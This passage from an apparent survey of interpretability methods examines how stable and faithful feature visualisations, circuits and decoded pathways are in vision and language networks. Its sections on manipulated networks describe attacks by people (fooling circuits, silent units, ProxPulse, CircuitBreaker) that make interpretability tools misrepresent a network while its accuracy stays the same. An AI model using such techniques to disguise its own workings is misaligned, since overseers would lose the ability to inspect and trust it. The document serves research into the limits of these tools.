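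### Repeating the search for an image

Searches from different random images usually converge to similar results, a finding that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, credit to Erhan and others (2009). *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six searches per class that began with the same noise image and used the same settings, with every random seed fixed. The results were similar but still differed.

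The regulariser, which steers the search towards natural-looking images, can have a larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that heavy smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the centre instead of the usual scattered fragments. They therefore smoothed heavily at first, then sharpened the centre more than the edges.

The settings can also affect how the network classifies the finished picture. Two of the images that Nguyen and colleagues synthesised for "grocery store" scored highest as "custard apple" and "fig". They expected that "grocery store" would easily score highest without a regulariser. A recognisable picture of figs therefore doesn't prove that the search was maximising the score for "fig".

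### Several images for one neuron

A repeatable search can still miss most of what a neuron responds to. The "grocery store" output of CaffeNet responds to rows of fruit, to a cashier at work and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues gave each kind of image its own search:

1. Collect real images that the neuron should respond to. For a class score, they used the roughly 1,300 training images of the class.
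2. Describe each image by the activations of a late layer, and sort the images into ten groups.
3. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each group.
4. Start the search from that average instead of from noise.

The searches gave clearly different pictures, such as peppers of several colours for "bell pepper", and the inside and outside of a cinema for "movie theater". Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden neurons, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each one most. They found several kinds of pattern in every layer, with more variety in the higher layers. The method illustrates this variety well, but it is a poor way to count the kinds of pattern, because they chose the number of groups in advance and the averaged photographs supply part of each final picture.

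Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain why random starts miss so much. Consider a neuron that detects stripes and hardly cares where they fall. Let $\theta$ be the position of the stripes, as an angle that goes once round the circle for each full stripe cycle, and suppose the activation is

$$a(\theta) = 0.9 + 0.1\cos\theta.$$

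Gradient ascent from almost any starting point ends at $\theta = 0$, where the activation is 1. Ten searches would therefore give ten identical pictures of stripes in one position. A researcher might conclude that the position matters, even though the activation never falls below 0.8, including when the stripes are in the opposite position.

Cadena and colleagues instead search for a whole batch of images at once and reward them for being different. For images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they maximise

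$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to the image, and $d$ is the distance between two images, measured by the activations of the layer below. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of naturalness, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of difference between images. Rewarding the smallest distance rather than the average prevents the search from producing two groups of near-identical images that lie far apart. They raised $\lambda$ until the average activation was about to fall below 90% of its maximum.

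In one early layer of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, they tested one neuron, at a single position, in each of the 256 channels. For every neuron, the smallest distance between images at least doubled, and for some it grew a hundredfold, while the activation fell by no more than 10%. Some neurons responded to a texture in any position, while others responded to a shape in a fixed place but in various sizes and colours. Neurons in a network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so most of this tolerance came from training.

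Such variety doesn't undermine a decoded pattern, because all the images activate the neuron and the right description is the whole set. For a single photograph, though, it leaves doubt about which version was present, as with a polysemantic neuron. A second search that ends at a much weaker activation is more worrying, because that search has failed. This happened in the four-neuron network, where a search stopped at a response of 1 when 2 was possible.

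### Small changes to the input

A tiny change in the photograph can change which neurons a rule selects. In the four-neuron network, moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) barely raises the response but, as before, activates $b_2$ and abruptly changes the gradient. The scores from integrated gradients are:

| Input | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
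| (1, 1.01) | −1 | 2.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

At 50% sparsity, $a_2$ becomes the most influential neuron in the first layer, so the selected neurons change from $\{a_1, b_1\}$ to $\{a_2, b_1\}$. But $a_2$ has no connection to $b_1$, so the new pair isn't a working pathway.

The proof that contribution pathways are locally linear doesn't rule this out. It shows that the gradient through a fixed pathway is constant near the photograph, but here the pathway changes. One neuron switching on should usually matter less in a large network, which has many neurons. The proof doesn't show how often a real pathway changes when a photograph shifts by a pixel, so that has to be measured.

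### New samples of data

A pathway for one photograph doesn't depend on a sample of examples. But class pathways and most circuits in language models come from averaging over many examples, and the averages change with the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a new sample changes the results.

Their circuits consist of edges, the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, which are much larger units than neurons. An edge's exact score is the change in the response when the signal along that edge is replaced with the signal from an altered prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this score across prompts was often about half its mean. When the score was estimated with a fast gradient-based method related to activation times gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

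Averaging reduces this noise but may not determine which edges should be kept. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Over 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will get the higher average about a quarter of the time. When a method keeps every edge above a threshold, errors this small can produce different circuits.

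Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on new data in three ways, for three language models. Their tasks were subject–verb agreement, picking a year later than the one in the prompt, and indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Overlap is again the Jaccard similarity, here between sets of edges. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

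| New data | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| A new set of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows cover slightly different tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. They suggest a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, which is an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn samples. The 0.561 for redrawn samples is far below that.

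The high error rates limit what can be concluded from the instability. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts describes the model poorly, so two such circuits can differ simply because both are bad. Méloux and colleagues treat the instability as consistent with there being several valid circuits, but not as proof, since small samples or rough estimates may cause part of the instability.

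### New settings

The same group also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, two versions of one method gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the later-year task. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet both matched the full model on about 80% of prompts. For indirect object identification, two settings gave circuits with only one edge in common, but circuits for this task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The later-year result is more troubling because the error rates are too similar to justify choosing one circuit over the other.

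Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger comparison on GPT-2 small, again with indirect object identification. He varied seven choices, including the search method, the method of switching off edges, the success measure, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

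That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can overlap a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one. About four pairs in five differ in size, based on the counts Mahale gives.

It is fairer to compare where in the network the circuits lie. About 48% were mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers. With circuit size held fixed, two circuits differed in location 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges, so location was more consistent than chance, but not by much. All the disagreement came from circuits with 2,000 or fewer of the model's 32,491 edges, so the circuits small enough to decode were also the least stable.

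Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its location and size, and the statements differed in 73% of pairs. Using a single measure of success, the most influential choice, reduced this only to 59%. The seed made almost no difference. Mahale's single-author study covers one model and one task, and he had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

### Different circuits that do the same work

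Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job if the network has several routes for the same signal. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by swapping circuits between inputs.

The researchers used a task in which the model copies a repeated sequence. After A B C D … A B C, for example, it should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They then extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. They extracted each circuit by pruning every edge whose removal barely changed the output.

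Circuits extracted from the same band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. This difference was statistically reliable and looked like evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

The swaps suggested the opposite. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits raised accuracy about equally in all bands, and had no effect on their own. Edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two separate rules. The tests detected the difference in six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components.

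The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which contained most of the edges in the other circuits. Their circuits also describe whole components, so the test could miss two circuits using the same attention head for different features.

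Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about his own circuits. He found that, once their overall accuracy was known, whether one circuit answered a prompt correctly barely helped predict whether another would. But his smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, and guesses would agree only by chance. His largest were right on about 95% and agreed on 92% of prompts, so they differed mainly in their rare mistakes. The two studies are consistent if circuits that work well are largely interchangeable and many of the circuits that defensible settings produce do not work well.

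The recurring parts of a circuit are better targets for decoding. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 57% to 82% of the edges present in every band appeared in all three extractions, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges present in only one band. If someone extracted a single circuit and named the pattern behind one of its rarer edges, that edge would often be missing from another extraction.

### Counting every circuit that fits

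Even if a search always returned the same circuit, there could be others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for them to try every possibility.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. A perfectly repeatable algorithm might return the same one of these 85 every time.

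Each of the 85 circuits also had many consistent readings, 535.8 on average. The group interpreted every neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "low" and "high", and the gate can change with where the division falls. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If "high" starts just above 0, the neuron is an OR gate (at least one input is 1). If "high" starts just above 1, it is an AND gate (both inputs are 1).

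The typical number of readings grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, probably because the neurons had less freedom. A classifier with 1,000 classes may be more constrained than these small networks for the same reason, but it is also much larger, and nobody can enumerate its circuits to find out which effect is stronger. As a partial test, the group trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

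Some of the 85 may satisfy the pruning objective without having produced the full network's output, like $\{a_2, b_2\}$ in the four-neuron network at (2, 1). Others may be alternatives that the network uses together, in which case each describes part of the computation. Conflicting readings of the same neuron are a more serious problem because they assign different meanings to identical activations. Finding only the input that activates the neuron most wouldn't settle the example above, since activation is highest under either reading when both inputs are 1.

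### What remains unmeasured for pathways

No one appears to have measured how stable pathway decoding is. The studies of language models compared edges and answers, but did not decode each circuit into a pattern. Khakzar and colleagues did decode pathways. Their result changed with the starting value of the routing gates, but they showed this for only one photograph.

The overlap figures can't replace the missing measurement of whether decoded patterns stay the same. Two pathways with few neurons in common might both decode to figs, because both searches raise the "fig" score, while two that share nearly all their neurons might have different top neurons, and so give a bird's eye in one case and feathers in the other. A direct test would choose pathways for many photographs and for slightly shifted copies of each, decode every pathway from several noise images, and record how often the pattern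 and the top neuron stayed the same.

### Training the network again

Neurons with the same number in two training runs need not do the same thing, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Comparing runs therefore requires matching neurons by what they do.

Most of the available evidence is about broader properties. Liu and colleagues trained again from different random starts, and both the cancellation they had measured and their reconstruction of a receptive field held up. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tigges and others followed two circuits through the training of Pythia models and across model sizes. The method of solving the task stayed stable, while the components that carried it out changed.

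A different architecture can change the patterns too. Cadena and colleagues compared VGG-19 with ResNet-50, which learned the same task, and found that the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 were far less tolerant to changes in a texture's position. None of these results comes from matching neurons between two copies of one network, so they don't show whether the bird's-eye neuron would reappear in a second VGG-16.

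Learned features may also differ between runs, even when the network stays fixed, because the sparse autoencoder that finds them starts from random numbers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a test with a very small autoencoder of 15 features on one layer of a language model. Across five training runs with different seeds, an average of 93.3% of features had a close match in another run. For large autoencoders, the paper cites a rate of about 30% from work by Paulo and Belrose. A pathway built from a large set of learned features may therefore contain many that a second run would not find. The most influential feature would then depend on the run, though the features' labels could still be correct.

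### Changing a network on purpose

Ordinary retraining changes a network by accident, but someone could also alter it deliberately so that its decoded patterns change while its answers stay the same. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this with synthesised images in *Don't trust your eyes*. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed dataset examples and circuits as well as synthesised images in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*.

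Both of their attacks continue training a trained network with two goals. The first is to keep its outputs close to the original ones. In the attack they call ProxPulse, the second is to make every channel in a layer respond strongly to a few chosen pictures and to anything close to them. The search for a synthesised image then ends up near those pictures.

On two layers of AlexNet, the attack worked almost completely. Most channels ended up with the same top dataset examples and nearly the same synthesised image. A layer's synthesised images had an average CLIP similarity above 0.98, where 1 means identical. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.5% to 56.0% in one case and 55.7% in the other.

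Whether the new pictures are misleading depends on how much the channels themselves changed. Nanfack and colleagues compared how each channel ranked ordinary images before and after the attack, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The average was 0.75 in the fifth convolutional layer, so those channels still behaved much as before on ordinary images, and the new pictures were a poor guide to them. In the fourth layer the average was −0.28, which means the channels had changed enough that their pictures should change too.

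Circuits resisted this attack. Nanfack and colleagues extracted them with the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues, which keeps the kernels that matter most to one channel. In the circuit they drew for a channel in the fifth layer, at least half the leading channels in each earlier layer stayed the same. When they kept only 30% of the kernels, the channel's synthesised image looked like the original again, because pruning removed the small component that the attack had added to the network.

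The second attack, CircuitBreaker, changes the circuit but keeps the final channel's image roughly the same. It lowers the scores of the kernels that had ranked highest, so that the method selects others. Nanfack and colleagues tried it on ten channels in each of three AlexNet layers, one channel at a time. Afterwards, the kernel rankings had little relation to the originals, except in the channel's own layer, and the images along the circuit had changed. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the altered circuits reproduced their channel's activations about as well as unaltered ones did. The old and new circuits both looked plausible, so someone who saw only the new one would have had no reason to suspect it.

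The new circuit may still be a correct account of the altered network, since the weights are different. The attack shows that two networks with the same accuracy can have different explanations. This matters when the person who supplies a network has a reason to disguise how it works, but it is not evidence that such changes arise in normal training. The attack became less effective when Nanfack and colleagues targeted several circuits at once without letting accuracy fall. They leave defences to future work. Pruning exposed ProxPulse in their examples, but they did not test pruning as a way of detecting altered networks, and CircuitBreaker targets the scores on which that pruning relies.

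## Whether decoded patterns describe what the network uses

A pattern that every search finds can still misdescribe the network. A synthesised image shows what activates a neuron most, but the network may process that image quite differently from the photographs it normally receives. Even when the image is accurate, people may not be able to use it to predict how the neuron will respond.

### Networks built to mislead

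Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose synthesised images have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. They started with InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In their main example, the neuron $F$ responds to feathers and the neuron $D$ to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and three neurons that combine the signals:

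$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

The constant $k$ must be at least as large as any activation of the doughnut neuron $D$ or the feather neuron $F$. Suppose that $k$ is 100, $D$ is 3 and $F$ is 8. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is 0, $C$ is 8, and $A$ copies $F$. For a synthesised image, $E$ is 0, so $B$ is 3, $C$ is 0, and $A$ copies $D$. A search that begins with noise keeps $E$ at 0 throughout, so the visualisation of $A$ shows a doughnut, even though $A$ responds only to feathers in photographs.

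The classifier can easily tell photographs from the images produced during a search, because even the intermediate images look nothing like photographs. It classified 99.49% of held-out test images correctly. By adding this "fooling circuit" to every output neuron, Geirhos and colleagues could shuffle the visualisations between classes, and with a small change they could replace them with a picture such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

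Their other method needs no classifier because synthesised images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does. If a sum $z$ never exceeds 10 for photographs, an added neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 10)$ stays at zero in normal use. When a search pushes $z$ to 40, the neuron outputs 30 and can steer the search from then on. Geirhos and colleagues added such "silent units" to one layer of a ResNet-50. All 512 channels in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the search began with a photograph instead of noise.

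Like the manipulated circuits in the previous section, these networks require someone with access to the weights and a reason to deceive. They prove that a visualisation can completely misrepresent a neuron's ordinary behaviour, but not that this happens in normal training.

### The route through an ordinary network

To look for the same problem in an unaltered InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues compared how the network processes photographs and synthesised images. They chose ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the 2017 method, which combines preconditioning with random transformations. In every layer, they then measured how similarly two images activated the neurons, using the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. They did this for three kinds of pair:

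- two photographs of the same class;
- two photographs of different classes;
- a photograph and a synthesised image for the same class.

The results were rescaled so that pairs of photographs from the same class score 1 and pairs from different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored about 0, meaning that a visualisation for a class resembled photographs of that class no more than photographs of other classes did.

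Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different edges and textures from a photograph of one. But the mismatch continued into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects. The similarity rose in the last third of the network, but this is only slightly reassuring because the search maximises the class score, so the activations just before that score have to become similar. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers can result from different routes through the earlier ones.

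The mismatch may arise because the network processes any unfamiliar image differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference values with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same NINCO class still resembled each other far more than the synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the mismatch, though the synthesised images may be much more unfamiliar than the NINCO photographs.

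Position could also contribute to the mismatch, because the comparison treats each position in a channel as a separate number. Photographs often have their subject near the centre, while synthesised images tend to contain scattered fragments. An image could have the right features in unusual places and still get a low score. Comparing whole channels would show how much of the mismatch is due to position.

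### A photograph's pathway and a synthesised image

Khakzar and colleagues chose the "fig" pathway from a photograph's activations, then decoded it by synthesising an image. The synthesised image describes the pathway's role in processing the photograph only if the network uses the pathway in much the same way for both images.

In the four-neuron network, the full network's best input activates none of the neurons that produced the response at (2, 1). Restricting the search to the pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$ solves this problem in this example, because the resulting input activates only those two neurons, even in the full network.

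Restricting the network to a pathway offers less protection when the network is large. At 98% sparsity, a VGG-16 pathway still has about 80 neurons if each channel counts as one, or about 260,000 if each position in a channel does. A few of these neurons could give the synthesised image its high "fig" score even if they hardly mattered for the photograph. The risk is greater for the most influential neuron, because Khakzar and colleagues decoded it with the entire network restored. The bird's eye may have activated that neuron through a route that played no part in its response to the photograph.

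To check this, one could run the decoded image through the full network, choose its pathway with the same contribution rule, and measure how much that pathway overlaps with the photograph's. A small overlap would mean the image describes a different computation.

Even a large overlap would not prove the decoding right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualisation of a cow on grass would activate much the same neurons as the photographs, but would wrongly suggest that the neuron detects cows.

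### What a maximum leaves open

Even a search that always finds the highest activation, by the normal route, leaves most of a neuron's behaviour unknown. Consider two functions of one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad g(x) = 2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both have their lowest value, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest value, 1, at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. Someone who knows only the two extreme inputs and their values can't tell $f$ from $g$, so they can't predict the value at $x = 0.5$.

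Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any rule that predicts a neuron's activation from its extremes, and for every neuron, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range between lowest and highest. In the worst case, the rule therefore does no better than always guessing the midpoint. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only increase. Of the types of function they studied, only constants and straight lines in one variable allowed a full guarantee.

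This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained neurons behave this way. A person may predict a particular neuron very well from its visualisation, but they can't know beforehand from the visualisation alone whether they will. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the proof would extend to a handful of the strongest dataset examples, since those also show only the top of the neuron's activation range.

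Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploration, but not for confirmation, and recommend always using it with other methods. On this view, the bird's eye is a reasonable hypothesis about the neuron, but the hypothesis needs a separate test. Geirhos and colleagues tested their ideas on only two networks, and measured the route through only one.

### Searches that stay closer to photographs

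Later methods try to keep the synthesised image on the network's normal route. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph $x_0$ and penalises changes that alter the activations of an early layer. With $h$ for those activations, $\Phi$ for the chosen neuron or score, and $\tau$ for a random transformation,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[\Phi(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\|\bigr].$$

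If $\lambda$ is zero, the image drifts towards an ordinary visualisation, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the photograph hardly changes. At values in between, the search exaggerates details already in the photograph.

In a test adapted from that of Geirhos and colleagues, these images activated the network much as photographs of the class did. On average, their activations were more similar to those of the photographs than the photographs' activations were to each other. The method guarantees some of this similarity, because it starts with a photograph and penalises changes in activation. But the penalty compares the image with only that photograph, so it does not guarantee similarity to the rest of the class.

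The method can also add features that the network did not detect in the photograph. When the search raised the "school bus" score for a picture of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, even though "school bus" was among the classes that the picture inhibited most. *Feature Accentuation* therefore combines the result with an attribution map, which hides changes in areas that contributed little to the neuron's activation or the score. It scales the map using many photographs, so a picture with no evidence of a bus can come out almost blank.

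This would work well for the "fig" photograph. Changing the photograph to increase the bird's-eye neuron's activation should exaggerate either the bird or the fruit, whichever had activated the neuron.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthesised image until a channel's activations, sorted by size, match those from a set of real reference images, rather than maximising the activations. Suppose the sorted activations are 4, 1, 0 and 0 for the reference images, and 4, 4, 4 and 3 for an image filled with copies of one object. Ordinary maximisation favours the copies, while this method removes most of them.

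For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird has little influence on the image produced for a neuron that detects beaks. They report that their images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods, including in a study with human participants.

With this improvement, a recognisable fig would be weak evidence that the network had relied on figs, as it is for images made by a generator. The target for "fig" would come from photographs of figs, so the method builds in activations like those of real figs.

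### What people learn from the images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can use a neuron's images to predict its behaviour. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little, either all synthesised with the 2017 method or all real photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

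Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with real ones, where guessing would give 50%. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With real images, they were also more confident and, when correct, almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, people who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels picked by hand for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than channels chosen at random.

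The synthesised images therefore contain useful information, but less than the photographs that Borowski and colleagues used as a simple baseline. The photographs are not necessarily better at showing what causes the activation, because participants can often answer correctly by looking for something that merely accompanies the cause.

### Newer models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the experiment to 767 neurons in nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

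None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants scored about 80% on all of them with real images. Real images helped more than synthesised ones for every model, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. However, that model's synthesised images helped much more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by using new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations rather than from the very end of the range. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with synthesised ones.

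In a single photograph, a neuron can be the most influential one in a pathway even when its activation is far below its maximum. The bird's-eye neuron may have had a fairly ordinary activation on the "fig" photograph, and people can apparently learn little about how a neuron behaves in that range from an image of what activates it most strongly.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder task is fair because a neuron's activations taper off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images that might represent different behaviour. But a smooth distribution can still contain several patterns. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to dogs and more weakly to cars.

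Geirhos and colleagues used the scores of 84 InceptionV1 neurons from this study to test whether simpler neurons are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. They measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of a search. Neurons whose gradients changed direction less were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. But they found no relation when they measured how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, so they regard the evidence as very preliminary.

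### Answers by elimination

Part of the scores in these experiments may not reflect understanding of the neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating images and rule out the new photograph that looked more like them.

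Elimination can change comparisons between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but subtracting participants' scores with uninformative images reverses the order. But elimination doesn't fully explain Borowski and colleagues' result. In one version of their task, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they had nothing to rule out. They still scored 65% with a synthesised image and 73% with a real one.

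Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single neurons. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine real images and maps of where the feature was active in them. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers on six vision transformers.

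| Model | Training | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People could often find a feature in a new photograph. The four general-purpose models at the bottom of the table did worse on both tasks than ViT-B, the conventionally trained model of the same size. The models' accuracy on standard vision tests didn't predict how interpretable they were, though six models are too few to rule out a relationship. Features confined to a small area were easier to interpret than diffuse ones.

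Participants were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor guide to their performance. This is a reason to be cautious about any decoded image that only the people who made it have judged, including those from the "fig" experiment. The study can't show how much the synthesised images helped, because participants always saw them together with real ones.

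### Covering part of a photograph

If synthesised images separate what activates a channel from what only appears alongside it, they should help people predict how the channel's activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. Someone who knows that a channel responds to the bird and not the branch should expect its activation to fall only when a patch covers the bird.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on channels of InceptionV1. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, with a square patch placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

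Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthesised images and 60% of the time with no reference images. They scored 66% to 67% with real photographs, with a mix of photographs and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The synthesised images helped a little, but showed no advantage over photographs in separating causes from their surroundings.

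Even the small gain may overstate what people learned about the channel. Someone who knew nothing about it could score 63% by choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, and would do equally well by choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the participants, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

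The test has limits. A square of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely, and for some photographs the two copies had similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. The results also varied widely between channels, so the images for some channels may be very informative even though the average was 67%.

### Linking the pattern to the response

Covering part of a photograph tests whether a pattern activates a neuron. When we decode the most influential neuron, we also claim that its response to the pattern helped produce the answer. Ablation alone can't establish this. When Melander and colleagues switched off the channels linked to "black widow", accuracy on that class fell, but the drop would have been the same whatever pattern anyone had assigned to them.

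A test of the whole claim has to change the pattern and also control the neuron. In the four-neuron network at (1, 2), the neuron $b_2$ has an activation of 2 and represents "$x_2$ exceeds $x_1$". The response is 3. The test has two steps:

1. Remove the pattern by raising $x_1$ to 2. This lowers $b_2$ to 0 and the response to 2.
2. Make the same change to the input, but hold $b_2$ at its original activation of 2. The response is now 4.

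The two results differ by 2, which is the part of the effect that passes through $b_2$. The first step alone would understate this part, because raising $x_1$ also raises $b_1$. Yao and colleagues applied the same principle to a language model when they changed a neuron while holding one attention head's signal constant.

A test on photographs could also expose a fooling circuit. The visualisation of $A$ suggests that pasting a doughnut into a photograph should raise $A$'s activation, but the doughnut will have no effect as long as the classifier $E$ labels the edited image a photograph.

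For the "fig" photograph, one could cover the bird and the fruit in turn, then switch off the bird's-eye neuron. The possible explanations of the bird's eye predict different results:

| Explanation | Bird covered | Fruit covered | Neuron switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron detects birds, which support "fig" | Its activation falls | Little change | "Fig" score falls |
| The neuron also detects dark, round things, and the fruit activated it | Little change | Its activation falls | "Fig" score falls |
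| The neuron detects birds, which count against "fig" | Its activation falls | Little change | "Fig" score rises |

To confirm the first explanation, one would also cover the bird while holding the neuron at its original activation. If the "fig" score then fell less than before, part of the bird's effect had passed through this neuron.

These predictions assume that the interventions have no side effects. A patch adds edges of its own, so one would need to compare its effect with that of patches of the same size elsewhere in the photograph. Switching off the neuron might leave the "fig" score unchanged because other neurons compensate, as happens with $a_1$ in the four-neuron network at (2, 1). A change in the predicted direction would therefore support a decoded pattern more strongly than no change would count against it.
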